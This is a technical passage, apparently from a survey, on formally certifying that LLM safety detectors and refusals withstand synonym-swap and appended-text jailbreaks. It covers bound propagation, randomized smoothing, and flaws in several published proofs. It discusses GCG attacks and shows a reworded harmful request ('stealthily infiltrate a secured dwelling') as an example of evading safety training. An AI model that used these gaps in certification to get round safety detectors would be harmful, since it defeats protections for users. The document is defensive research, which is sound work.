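The advantage over intervals appears when $q$ and $k$ depend on the same input. For the tiny detector that multiplied $a$ by $4 - a$, the lower plane becomes $a + (4 - a) - 1 = 3$, which is the exact minimum, while intervals gave 1.

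Softmax also requires bounds on the exponential function and on division. The exponential curves upwards, so the straight line joining its values at the two ends of the input interval lies above it on that interval, and a tangent lies below it. The verifier bounds $1/y$ in the same way, where $y$ is the softmax denominator. It then treats the division as multiplication by $1/y$ and uses the planes again to bound the product.

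At the end, the verifier has a linear function $w \cdot x + c$ that never exceeds the margin, meaning the score of the right label minus the score of the other. If the embedding $x$ of one word may move a distance of up to $\varepsilon$ from its original position $x_0$, the margin is at least

$$w \cdot x_0 + c - \varepsilon \|w\|.$$

A positive result proves that the label can't change. The planes depend on $\varepsilon$, because a larger region gives wider intervals for $q$ and $k$. To find the certified radius, the verifier therefore repeats the whole calculation for different values of $\varepsilon$ and narrows in on the largest one that gives a positive result.

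The verifier can build these functions forwards from the embeddings or backwards from the output. Working backwards gives tighter bounds but is slow in attention layers, because every position depends on every other. Shi and colleagues work forwards through attention and backwards through the rest. On small models trained on business reviews, this gave an average radius of 0.946 in 26 seconds. Working only backwards gave 0.947 in 140 seconds, and working only forwards gave 0.599 in 12 seconds. The combined method saves this much time only when few words can change, because the forward functions need separate coefficients for each of those words, so much of the saving would disappear in a certificate for a whole synonym set.

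### What the planes certify

Shi and colleagues trained transformers with one to three layers to label reviews positive or negative. They took ten correctly labelled texts of at most 32 words from each dataset and let one word's embedding move in any direction. For comparison, they tried every word in the vocabulary at that position and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the label, which is an upper limit on the true safe radius. The table gives averages over texts and positions.

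| Dataset and layers | Nearest word that changes the label | Certified with intervals | Certified with planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 1.005 | 0.00031 | 0.483 |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 1.103 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 1.090 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 |
| SST, 1 layer | 0.658 | 0.00027 | 0.454 |
| SST, 2 layers | 0.628 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 |
| SST, 3 layers | 0.590 | 0.0000000007 | 0.173 |

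Each extra layer divided the certified radius by roughly 300 to 1,400 with intervals, and by 1.4 to 3.2 with planes. The distance to the nearest label-changing word hardly changed, so the deeper models weren't clearly more fragile against real words. Much of the decline probably comes from looser bounds, although some may come from points between words where the deeper networks actually fail.

When two words could change, in texts of at most 16 words, the average radii for three-layer models fell to 0.035 on Yelp and 0.083 on SST. Shi and colleagues didn't attempt BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly. They simplified their models by removing the variance terms from the normalization layers. This tightened the bounds and left accuracy about the same, but the certificates apply only to the simplified design.

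In a one-layer model, the radii relative to the length of each word's vector were smallest for words such as "terrible", "great" and "perfect", and largest for full stops and "the". If refusals work similarly, the radii in a harmful request will be smallest for the words that signal harm, such as "secretly", which are also the words whose synonyms matter most.

### Combining two planes

The first upper plane is sometimes the worse of the two, as at (3, 1) in the example. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use both. Their verifier, BuFFeT, starts from the lower of the two planes at each point, which it writes as

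$$\min(U_1, U_2) = U_1 - \text{ReLU}(U_1 - U_2).$$

This surface has a fold, and carrying every fold through the network would make the calculation grow exponentially. BuFFeT replaces the ReLU with a straight line of slope $\alpha$, which gives a single plane again:

$$(1 - \alpha)\, U_1 + \alpha\, U_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the plane of Shi and colleagues. In the example, $\alpha = 1/2$ gives $2q + 2k - 3$, which equals 5 wherever $q + k = 4$. Each of the original planes rises to 7 at one end of that line. The true maximum on the line is 4.

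The paper has two ways of choosing $\alpha$. The fast rule picks one of the two planes for each product, depending on whether $U_1 - U_2$ extends further above zero or below it. The printed formula calculates this range from the intervals of $q$ and $k$ alone, which always gives equal and opposite limits (−4 and 4 in the example), so the rule can't favor either plane without tighter limits. The slower method adjusts all the slopes together to raise the lower limit on the margin, much as training adjusts a network's weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so even a poor search that wastes time can't produce a false certificate.

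Liu and colleagues tested ten models on the same two kinds of review. Eight were transformers with one, two, three or six layers, and two were four-layer TinyBERT models, which are compressed versions of BERT. Each model had 140 tasks, 1,400 in all, and each task allowed one word to change. In one-layer models, the new method barely improved on the old one. In six-layer models, the slower version of the new method certified radii up to 3.6 times as large, and for TinyBERT up to about 2.7 times. The slower version did worse than the old method on only one task.

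These are the largest gains, and the paper plots the absolute radii without listing them or giving the sentence lengths. If each extra layer roughly halves the radius, as in the three-layer SST model, a 3.6-fold gain makes up for fewer than two layers. Computing the improved bounds also takes much longer. The average time per task rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes for six layers on SST, and from about 4 seconds to almost 5 minutes for TinyBERT on the same data.

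### Keeping track of shared uncertainty

Zonotopes preserve the relationships between numbers in a different way. The verifier writes each uncertain number as a central value plus multiples of shared symbols, each of which can be anything from −1 to 1. In the example, $q = 2 + e$ and $k = 2 - e$. Their sum is exactly 4 because the two uncertainties cancel. Their product is

$$(2 + e)(2 - e) = 4 - e^2.$$

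Since $e^2$ lies between 0 and 1, the verifier can replace it with $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 e'$, where $e'$ is a new symbol. The product becomes $3.5 - 0.5e'$, which covers [3, 4], the exact range.

Each nonlinear step can add a symbol, and every later number may depend on it. A long text in a deep model produces a huge number of symbols. The verifier can merge the least important ones to save memory, but this discards some of the relationships that made the bounds tight.

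Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues brought this approach to transformers in 2021, and Liu and colleagues describe their certification as faster and more precise. Ordinary zonotopes are suited to boxes, but the new "multi-norm" zonotopes can also represent the round regions that come from limiting an embedding's distance from its starting point. Bonaert and colleagues also certified small sentiment classifiers against synonym substitution when every word in a sentence could change, which is close to the property needed for refusals. Liu and colleagues didn't compare BuFFeT with this method, so their experiments don't show which gives tighter bounds.

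### An exact answer for softmax

An exact bound also exists for one step of attention. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives the lowest possible weighted average when a verifier knows only an interval for each score. Suppose three words have the values 1, 2 and 3, and each score is between 0 and 1. Interval rules allow every weight to be as low as 0.155, which gives a bound of $0.155 \times (1 + 2 + 3) = 0.93$, even though a weighted average of 1, 2 and 3 can't be below 1.

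The real average is lowest when the smallest values have the highest scores. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that, with the values sorted from smallest to largest, setting the first few scores to their upper limits and the rest to their lower limits gives the minimum. With three words, the four possible cut-offs give averages of 2, 1.64, 1.73 and 2, so the exact minimum is 1.64. For 100 words, the verifier compares 101 cases instead of all $2^{100}$ combinations of limits.

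They tested this on image classifiers with a single attention block, not on text. When each pixel could change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, it raised the share of correctly classified images they could certify from 20.3% to 77.8% for a model that tells handwritten zeros from ones. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

No sound verifier can improve on this bound using only the score intervals and the values. A tighter bound needs information that the intervals leave out, such as whether two scores rise and fall together. Softmax is also only one source of looseness. When Liu and colleagues combined their method with another improved softmax bound on a three-layer text model, the lower limit on the margin improved by an average of 1.6%.

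### The size of the models

The largest text transformers in these experiments, by parameter count, are those of Liu and colleagues. The word embeddings don't make the proof harder, because the verifier starts from the vectors they produce. The table therefore gives approximate parameter counts for the layers alone, calculated from their dimensions, beside the full size of a chat model.

| Model | Layers | Parameters |
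|---|---|---|
| Largest model of Shi and colleagues | 3 | 1.6 million |
| TinyBERT | 4 | 4.6 million |
| Largest standard model of Liu and colleagues | 6 | 9.4 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 8 billion |

Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model that is small by current standards, has about 850 times as many parameters as the largest certified model. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the chat models in the refusal tests described earlier, has almost 3,000 times as many.

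Depth may be the greater problem. If every layer beyond the third halved the certified radius, a 32-layer model's radius would be about 500 million times smaller than a three-layer model's. This extrapolates from models with only up to three layers, and better bounds or training for certification could slow the decline. The text models in these experiments had no such training, but in the smaller networks described earlier, it increased the number of certificates from almost none to many.

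Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, split the work across two GPUs using techniques from large-model training. One technique splits both the weights and the verifier's coefficients, which halved peak memory on each GPU. But it falls back on plain intervals for some intermediate bounds, and in a six-layer image classifier this moved the final bounds by as much as 792.

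The other technique splits only the stored weights and reassembles them one layer at a time. It gives exactly the same bounds as a single processor, and it cut peak memory use by 34% to 39% in very wide feed-forward networks. It saves little when most of the memory holds something other than weights. The strongest verifiers divide a hard problem into many cases and store adjustable slopes for every neuron in each case. For one classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, these slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes. The only transformer in the study was an image model with 0.3 megabytes of weights, and verifying it used about 1 gigabyte on each processor. To handle much larger models, a verifier would have to split the slopes as well, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin name as the next step.

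### The 2026 verification contest

The annual contest for verification programs shows a similar gap. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 programs run on shared sets of problems with fixed time limits. One set, safeNLP, has two text tasks: recognizing when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and recognizing certain medical questions.

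The proofs in safeNLP cover a small classifier, not the transformer that supplies its input. The transformer, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a vector, which the benchmark reduces to 30 numbers. The classifier, a network with about 4,000 parameters, then labels the reduced vector. Researchers altered sentences by changing characters and words and by having a language model rewrite them, then drew a box around the resulting vectors. Contestants had 20 seconds to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. A new rewording is therefore covered only if its vector happens to fall inside the box.

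Another set does require proofs about transformers, but only transformers that classify images. The two networks have two and three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Each pixel may change by up to 1/255 of its range. The set excludes cases that a basic linear-relaxation method could prove, so its problems are harder than a random selection.

Parameter count alone doesn't determine what a verifier can attempt. The contest also included an image network with 138 million parameters and no attention, although some of the problems for that network involved changing only one pixel. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, which is based on linear relaxation, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by proof or counterexample.

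Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. AI may therefore speed up verifier development, but users also need to know that the verifiers are correct. When a contestant reports that a property holds, the organizers don't yet require a proof that another program could check. They recorded 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample.

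### Whether the regions contain any synonyms

A certified radius is useful for synonym substitution only if the synonyms lie within it. The comparison by Shi and colleagues doesn't show whether they do, because the nearest word that changes the label may not be a synonym. On Yelp, the radius certified for the three-layer model is 0.072, about one-fifteenth of the distance to that word, and the certified region might contain no word other than the original.

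The minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 that Ye and colleagues required of synonyms gives a rough sense of scale. For vectors of length 1, words exactly at that limit are

$$\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.8} \approx 0.63$$

apart. A radius of 0.072 would reach only words with a similarity of at least 0.997, and a radius of 0.173 only those with at least 0.985. Even the one-layer radii, at 0.45 to 0.48, would miss many permitted synonyms. The embeddings in the tested models may have other lengths and a different arrangement, so these numbers are only a guide. They do suggest that the three-layer certificates cover few real substitutions.

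Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a ball around a word's embedding may contain few meaningful words. A ball also fits a synonym set inefficiently, because it extends equally in every direction. In the two-coordinate example, "enter" is at (1, 3) and "infiltrate" is at (3, 1). A circle around "enter" that reaches "infiltrate" has an area of about 25, while the box around all three synonyms has an area of 4. With hundreds of coordinates, the difference can be far greater.

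The same planes work for boxes, and Liu and colleagues suggest combining BuFFeT with boxes. A verifier might then certify a synonym set even if it can't certify a ball large enough to contain the same words. But every changeable word needs its own region, and both teams' published radii allow only one or two words to change.

### Models that are easier to verify

Because existing transformers are hard to bound, a developer could choose a design that is easier to verify. One option is to limit the network's sensitivity, as Bouri and Saoud did for smaller networks. A single number, the Lipschitz constant $K$, can replace their matrix. Changing the input by a distance $\delta$ changes the output by at most $K\delta$. If a detector's score is above its threshold by $m$, no change smaller than $m/K$ can alter the verdict. Once the verifier has $K$, it needs only one division per prompt.

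Ordinary attention has no such constant that holds for all inputs. For example, suppose three positions have the one-number vectors $0$, $t$ and $-t$, and each number serves as its own query, key and value. If the first number changes slightly, the output at that position changes $(2t^2 + 1)/3$ times as much. This rate is 1 for $t = 1$ and 67 for $t = 10$, and grows without limit as $t$ increases. A developer can avoid the problem by restricting the size of the vectors or calculating the attention scores in another way.

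The constants then multiply from layer to layer. A transformer layer usually has two blocks, and each adds its result to its input. If a block's result has a constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, so the 64 blocks of a 32-layer model give a limit of $2^{64}$, or about $2 \times 10^{19}$. Reducing each block's constant to 0.1 lowers the limit for the whole model to about 450. But such blocks can respond only weakly to their inputs, which may prevent the model from learning what it needs. Reducing the constants in an existing chatbot would also require retraining it.

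Another option is to convert the model into a weighted automaton, a machine that reads one word at a time. The simplest kind has a fixed number of states, and each word moves it to another state and adds a number to its score. A verifier can find the lowest score over all rewordings by storing only the lowest total for each state after each position. For a machine with 100 states and the 100-word text with five options per word, this takes about 50,000 steps.

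Converting the transformer to an automaton is the hard step. A fast way to turn every transformer into a small automaton with exactly the same verdicts would also give a fast way to solve the NP-hard problems that transformers can encode. An approximate automaton may be much smaller, but a proof about it applies to the original model only if someone also proves how far the two can differ on the prompts in $B(x)$, which is another verification problem for the transformer.

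Some exact methods change the attention mechanism instead. Liu and colleagues describe one for transformers that use sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can give words a weight of exactly zero. A general-purpose optimization solver can then solve the verification problem, but this is practical only for smaller models than linear relaxation can handle.

Recurrent networks and state-space models don't compare every pair of positions. Xie and Alanwar found that intervals can certify small ones, but their best network lost the information from a review within a few thousand words. A chatbot needs a longer memory than that, and using one of these networks would mean giving up the transformer design that most current models use. Developers can keep that design if they average a model's verdicts over randomly altered prompts, because the resulting guarantee doesn't depend on how the model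 calculates its answer.

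## What can be guaranteed by averaging over randomly altered words?

Randomized smoothing replaces a detector's output for a prompt with its average output over many randomly altered copies of the prompt. Changing a few words can shift this average only by a limited amount, and the limit doesn't depend on how the detector works. A developer can therefore certify a transformer of any size by running it many times, even if its weights are secret.

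Let $f(z)$ be 1 if the detector labels a text $z$ harmful and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p(z \mid x)$ be the probability that the random alteration turns the prompt $x$ into $z$. The smoothed score is

$$g(x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, f(z),$$

and the smoothed detector labels $x$ harmful if $g(x)$ is at least a threshold $\tau$, such as 0.5.

The earlier argument that a verifier which can only submit prompts must try them all still holds for $f$, which remains uncertified. It doesn't apply to the smoothed detector, because it relied on a model that fails on a single prompt. If $f$ fails on one text in $10^{31}$, that text usually has a tiny weight in every average, so the smoothed detector may not fail anywhere.

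### Averaging over synonyms

In SAFER, Ye and colleagues alter a text by replacing each word $w$ with a random choice from a replacement set $P_w$, which is usually larger than the synonym set available to the attacker. They build $P_w$ by grouping $w$ with its synonyms, the synonyms of those synonyms, and so on. If the group has fewer than 100 words, $P_w$ is the whole group. Otherwise, $P_w$ contains the 100 words in the group most similar to $w$.

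When an attacker swaps $w$ for a synonym $w'$, the random replacements come from $P_{w'}$ instead of $P_w$. Let $q_w$ be the share of $P_w$ that also belongs to $P_{w'}$, for the synonym with the least overlap. The two sets have the same size, so each word they share is equally likely before and after the swap. If the attacker changes several words, a random copy of the original is also a possible copy of the altered text with a probability of at least the product of their $q$ values. Such copies contribute equally to both scores. In the worst case, the detector flags all the other copies of the original and none of the other copies of the altered text, so

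$$g(x') \ge g(x) - \Big(1 - \prod_i q_i\Big),$$

where the product runs over the changed words.

Suppose each of the five replaceable words in the locked-house request has an overlap of 0.95. The product of the five overlaps is 0.77, so a score of 0.99 can't fall below 0.76. If each overlap is 0.8, the product is only 0.33, so even a perfect score gives no certificate at a threshold of 0.5.

If the rows of the synonym table are complete groups, every overlap is 1. All 288 prompts then draw their random copies from the same distribution and have the same smoothed score. A detector that flags 287 of them gives each prompt a smoothed score of 0.997, so its smoothed version flags all 288, including the one the original detector misses. Real groups, as noted earlier, can link words as different as "good" and "bad". The cap of 100 keeps most such words apart, but it lowers the overlaps.

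Ye and colleagues varied the cap for a small convolutional network that classifies film reviews. The attacker could change every word.

| Cap on the replacement set | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

With two labels, a certificate requires the product of the overlaps to exceed 0.5. For a review with 100 replaceable words, the typical overlap must then exceed 0.993, so nearly all the words must have the same replacement set as all their synonyms. A higher cap makes such matches more common, but it also mixes words with different meanings, which probably explains the fall in accuracy.

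On film reviews, SAFER did only slightly better than interval bound propagation, which certified 79.74%. On Amazon reviews, SAFER certified 24.92%, compared with 14.00% for interval bound propagation. SAFER's main advantage is that it also works with models that interval bound propagation can't handle, such as BERT.

### Averaging over hidden words

Another option is to hide words instead of replacing them. Each word independently becomes a blank with probability $\beta$. Suppose the attacker changes $d$ words, and imagine hiding the same positions in the original and in the altered prompt. With probability $\beta^d$, all the changed words are hidden and the two copies are identical. In the remaining cases, at least one changed word is visible, and the detector may flag the copy of the original but not the copy of the altered prompt. If the original has the score $p_A$, then

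$$g(x') \ge p_A - (1 - \beta^d).$$

This bound holds whatever the new words are, so it covers every possible synonym set without needing a list.

With $\beta = 0.9$, a score of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, the certified radius is five words. If five words change, $0.9^5 = 0.59$ and the score can't fall below 0.54. If six change, $0.9^6 = 0.53$ and the lower limit is 0.48, which is below the threshold. But the detector has to reach a score of 0.95 with, on average, only one word in ten visible. That might be possible for a long prompt that mentions its harmful purpose repeatedly.

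The certificate doesn't cover even one swap in "Explain how to secretly enter a locked house". If each of the eight words is blanked with probability $\beta = 0.9$, a copy is completely blank with probability $0.9^8 = 0.43$. A sensible detector doesn't flag a blank prompt, so the probability $p_A$ that it flags a copy is at most 0.57. A single swap could lower this to 0.47, which is below the 0.5 needed for a majority.

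Hiding fewer words helps only a little. If the detector passes blank prompts, the guaranteed score after $d$ swaps is at most $\beta^d - \beta^8$. For one swap, this bound peaks at 0.65, when $\beta$ is 0.74. The maximum is 0.47 for two swaps and 0.17 for all five. At a threshold of 0.5, masking therefore can't certify more than one swap in this request, even with a detector that flags "a" on its own.

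Chen and colleagues make a related argument. Suppose hiding $K$ particular words leaves nothing harmful, and the detector then passes the prompt. The score is then at most $1 - \beta^K$, which limits the guarantee to $\beta^d - \beta^K$. This is zero or less once the attacker may change $K$ words. If the $K$ words are "secretly" and "enter", masking can cover at most one swap at any threshold above zero. This limit is reasonable when the attacker can choose any words, since two changes could turn the request into "Explain how to properly paint a locked house", but it is too pessimistic when the attacker can only use synonyms.

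### The worst detector with the same score

Chen and colleagues generalize the calculation to other kinds of random alteration by treating it as a knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag with items that each have a weight and a value. Every possible altered copy $z$ is an item. Its weight is $p(z \mid x)$, its probability under the original prompt, and its value is $p(z \mid x')$, its probability under the attacker's prompt. Putting a copy in the bag means the detector flags it.

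The total weight in the bag must equal the known score $p_A$. The total value is the score on the attacker's prompt, so the worst detector is the one that minimizes it. Packing the copies with the lowest ratio of value to weight first, and a fraction of the last one if necessary, gives this minimum.

For masking with $\beta = 0.9$ and five swaps, copies that show a changed word have a total weight of 0.41 and no value, because the attacker's prompt can't produce them. For all other copies, value equals weight. Packing a weight of 0.95 therefore takes 0.41 from the copies with no value and 0.54 from the others, which gives a total value of 0.54, the same as before.

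Chen and colleagues call this bound tight because the packing describes a possible detector that scores 0.95 on the original prompt and 0.54 on the attacker's. Someone who knows only the 0.95 can't rule this detector out, so no method could guarantee more than 0.54 from this information. The real detector may do much better. The worst-case detector flags every copy that shows an original word and passes many copies that show only the substitutes, which is strange behaviour when the substitutes are synonyms. Ye and colleagues prove that their bound is tight in the same sense.

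A better guarantee therefore needs more information about the detector. Chen and colleagues suggest using its scores on several reference prompts, which would exclude many strange detectors but might make the problem too hard to solve by simple sorting. They also consider detectors that answer only yes or no, which rules out the fractional item. This can tighten the bound, but the exact calculation can take exponential time, so they didn't use it in their experiments.

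The knapsack method also handles noise that replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. For the same score and typical noise levels, this noise gives a radius at least as large as masking does, but any advantage disappears as the vocabulary grows. With 50,257 tokens, the two radii were equal in 11 of the 12 cases that Chen and colleagues compared.

### Certified radii for safety detectors

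Chen and colleagues applied the method to 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set. Each detector was a chat model instructed to answer only "safe" or "unsafe". The team altered each token with probability 0.1, and a separate language model tried to restore the text before the detector read it. The restoration doesn't weaken the proof, because it works on each copy separately after the random alteration and so counts as part of $f$. The table gives the average number of token substitutions that the certificates cover.

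| Detector | Masking | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

The researchers also estimated how many tokens someone would have to remove from each request to make it harmless. They estimated that requests stay harmful after any 2.12 changes on average, so the certificates for GPT-4o are close to the most one would want against arbitrary replacements. When GPT-4o restored the masked text for the Llama-3 detector, the average radius rose to 2.76. GPT-4o can sometimes guess a harmful request from its context even without the critical words.

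These results depend on a very low threshold. The smoothed detector labels a prompt harmful if it flags at least 0.0046% of the copies, or about one in 22,000. With $\beta = 0.1$ and masking, even a prompt with a perfect score is guaranteed a score of only 0.1 after one swap, 0.01 after two and 0.001 after three. In a test on six combinations of detector and noise, raising the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 reduced the average radius to zero.

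To choose the threshold, Chen and colleagues ran the detector on 100,000 copies of each prompt in a harmless set. If it flagged none of a prompt's copies, they could be 99% confident that the prompt's score was below 0.0046%. But they didn't test the threshold on new prompts, so the rate of false alarms in ordinary use is unknown.

For the locked-house request, the score that masking with $\beta = 0.1$ can guarantee after five swaps is at most $0.1^5 = 0.00001$. This is below even the low threshold, so masking cannot certify the full set of 288 prompts. If every word is a single token, a radius of two covers the 59 prompts with at most two swaps. A developer could check those by running an ordinary detector 59 times, whereas each of these certificates used a million altered copies. The certificate does cover far more than synonyms, since there are about $7 \times 10^{10}$ ways to replace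 up to two of eight tokens with others from the vocabulary.

Chen and colleagues report a larger average radius, 6.41 tokens, for a Llama-3-8B detector, but in a setting designed for attacks that append text. They added 20 copies of a padding string to the end of each request and applied random replacement with $\beta = 0.25$ to everything after the first ten tokens. The detector's score stays high because the opening words are always intact and most of the altered region contains nothing important. The radius counts only substitutions within that region. If the locked-house request is no longer than ten tokens, it lies entirely outside that region, so the certificate covers none of its synonym swaps.

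### Filters that break the proof

Some newer papers report larger radii from filtering the copies or protecting part of the prompt. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) aims to remove copies whose meaning has changed. It replaces random words with synonyms, represents each altered text as a vector, groups similar vectors and counts votes only from the largest group. With GPT-3.5, the paper reports average certified radii of 1.58 words for the sentiment of film-review sentences, 3.51 for the topics of news articles and 1.16 for the answers to maths problems.

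The filter invalidates the guarantee because the proof limits how far the vote can shift among all the copies, and the vote within the largest group can shift much more. Suppose 51% of the copies form one group and vote for the right label, while the other 49% form a second group and vote for the wrong one. Only the largest group's votes count, so the right label gets all of them. If a word swap then moves 2% of the copies into the second group, that group becomes the largest and the right label gets no votes. The paper's theorem about filtering assumes that the filter increases the right label's share, then applies the limit for all the copies to the filtered share.

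A filter could preserve the proof if it accepted or rejected each copy without using the original prompt or the other copies, and counted every rejected copy as a vote for the wrong label. It would then be part of $f$, like the restoration step of Chen and colleagues. But it could no longer raise the right label's share by discarding votes.

Without the filter, the reported radii are only slightly smaller, at 1.51, 3.38 and 1.05, but their proof has a problem too. It assumes that two prompts produce identical copies whenever the random alteration replaces all the words on which they differ. The method replaces each word with one of its synonyms, and "secretly" and "quietly" may have different synonyms, so the copies may differ. The assumption would hold if the method replaced words with blanks. Ye and colleagues account for the difference in synonyms with their overlap $q$, but CluCERT has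 no equivalent.

Wang and colleagues also reduce the possible shift by a factor that they estimate rather than bound. The estimate assumes that whether a copy of the altered text shows a changed word is unrelated to the model's verdict on the corresponding copy of the original. An attacker would choose words that violate this assumption. Finally, the radius applies to the text after a language model has removed the less important words. Changing one word of the full text could lead that model to keep different words, so a single swap could count as several.

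In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) use stratified ablation, which hides random tokens in the user's request but always keeps the system's instructions and formatting. Keeping those tokens doesn't harm the proof, because the attacker can't change them. The proof's error is in the inequality that turns votes into a radius.

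Let $\rho$ be the probability that all the changed tokens are hidden. The leading label can lose up to $1 - \rho$ of the vote and its rival can gain as much, so a certificate needs a lead of more than $2 - 2\rho$. The paper's proof derives this condition, but its theorem and algorithm require a lead of only $1 - 2\rho$. That threshold is too low by 1, which is the largest possible lead.

The weaker condition fails for a simple detector. Suppose the detector flags every copy of the locked-house request except those in which the word "dwelling" is visible. If each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, a changed token is hidden with probability 0.3. The printed condition requires a lead of 0.4, and the detector has a lead of 1, so the algorithm certifies one swap. But after "house" becomes "dwelling", the new word is visible in 70% of the copies, and the majority verdict changes to harmless.

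The correct condition needs $\rho$ to be above one half, which sharply reduces the possible radii.

| Share of tokens kept | Reported radius | Largest radius under the correct condition |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14.6 (average) | 0 |
| 30% | 22.5 (average) | 1 |
| 10% | 28 (median) | 6 |

The reported average of 14.6 is too large even under the printed condition, because a unanimous vote among 100,000 copies at the paper's confidence level would certify at most seven changes.

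The paper's tests against attacks don't depend on this inequality. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to judge requests with missing words, and in the tests they lowered the success rate of GCG, an attack that appends optimized text to a request, from 84.2% to 1.2%. Such training could also strengthen a valid certificate, because it raises the score $p_A$.

### Guarantees against inserted text

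Other defences target attackers who leave the harmful request intact and add something to it. SmoothLLM (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) changes random characters in several copies of a prompt, asks the chatbot to answer each one, and returns an answer that agrees with the majority on whether to comply. Robey and colleagues had found that randomly changing 10% of the characters in the strings that GCG appends reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%.

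Their certificate turns this fragility into an assumption. A successful string is "$k$-unstable" if it stops working exactly when at least $k$ of its characters change. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a random alteration changes at least $k$ characters of the string, which follows from counting the possible positions. With $N$ copies, the defence succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t = \lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t} \alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

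In a prompt of 240 characters that ends with a 100-character attack string, changing 24 random characters alters about ten characters of the string on average. If $k$ is 6, the attack fails on most copies, and the majority vote makes the defence even more reliable.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, each with 7 billion parameters. They found that attacks become less successful as more characters change, but that the success rate doesn't drop abruptly to zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with random character changes, they fitted the curve

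$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013,$$

which falls below 5% at six changed characters. Their certificate therefore allows an attack to survive $k$ or more changes with a probability of up to $\varepsilon$. This is more realistic, but they estimate $\varepsilon$ from the average success of known attacks. A new attack string could be sturdier than the average, and the certificate wouldn't apply to it.

Neither version covers synonym swaps, because a model can usually still understand a reworded request, such as "Outline how to stealthily infiltrate a secured dwelling", with a few typos in it. If that wording gets past the model's safety training, most of the altered copies may get past it too, and the majority vote would favour the harmful answer. Kumarappan and Mehrotra leave changes of meaning and wording to future work.

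The knapsack method can certify the same kind of character noise without assuming that attacks are fragile. With GPT-4o as the detector, Chen and colleagues obtained an average radius of 3.84 characters. Replacing "secretly" with "covertly" changes five characters, more than that average, and replacing "house" with "home" changes the text's length, which their certificates don't cover.

Chen and colleagues compare their method with erase-and-check, a method by Kumar and colleagues. Erase-and-check deletes tokens from the prompt in many different ways, checks each shortened version with a detector and rejects the prompt if the detector flags any of them. Suppose an attacker appends ten tokens to a harmful request, and erase-and-check tries deleting up to 20 from the end. One of the shortened versions is then the original request, so if the detector flags that request, the method is certain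 to reject the longer prompt, whatever the ten tokens are.

This argument fails for substitutions, because deletion can't bring back a word the attacker has replaced. For example, deleting "stealthily" and "infiltrate" from the reworded request doesn't bring back "secretly enter". The method can also be too strict about added text. Chen and colleagues point out that a dangerous request followed by "Do not answer this" may reasonably count as harmless, but a detector guaranteed against any short addition has to reject it.

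### The cost of a smoothed verdict

Nobody can average over every possible copy, so these certificates rely on samples. Chen and colleagues used a million copies of each request to calculate a lower limit for $p_A$ with 99% confidence. The complete set of certificates took about two weeks on eight H800 processors. The 99% applies to each request separately, so if 50 certificates each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 39%.

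Using a certified detector also takes a lot of computation. The guarantee applies to the detector's average verdict over randomly altered copies, not its verdict on the original prompt, so the operator has to generate and judge random copies of every incoming prompt. In the masking example with a guaranteed score of 0.54 and a threshold of 0.5, a vote among 100 copies would be wrong about 18% of the time at that score. Reducing this to 1% would take about 800 copies.

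The low threshold in the AdvBench experiments makes this problem much worse. If a prompt's score is exactly 0.0046%, the operator needs to run the detector on about 100,000 altered copies to have a 99% chance of at least one being flagged. A system that runs the detector only a few times per prompt would miss most prompts with that score, even though the certificate counts them as detected.

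## What do noise and adversarial training in embedding space achieve for large language models?

Masking hides a word from the detector entirely, so a masking certificate can't distinguish replacing "secretly" with "covertly" from replacing it with "properly". Distances between embeddings can distinguish these swaps. Researchers have used these distances in two ways that avoid tracing bounds through the network. One is to add random noise to the embeddings, which can certify a distance within which the refusal holds. The other is to train the model to refuse even when an adversary shifts the embeddings, which gives no formal guarantee.

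### Certifying a distance

Gaussian smoothing adds an independent random number to every coordinate of every embedding, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed score $g(x)$ is the probability that the detector flags such a noisy copy. If the original prompt has the score $p_A$ and the attacker moves the embeddings by a total distance $d$, then

$$g(x') \ge \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

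where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $t$.

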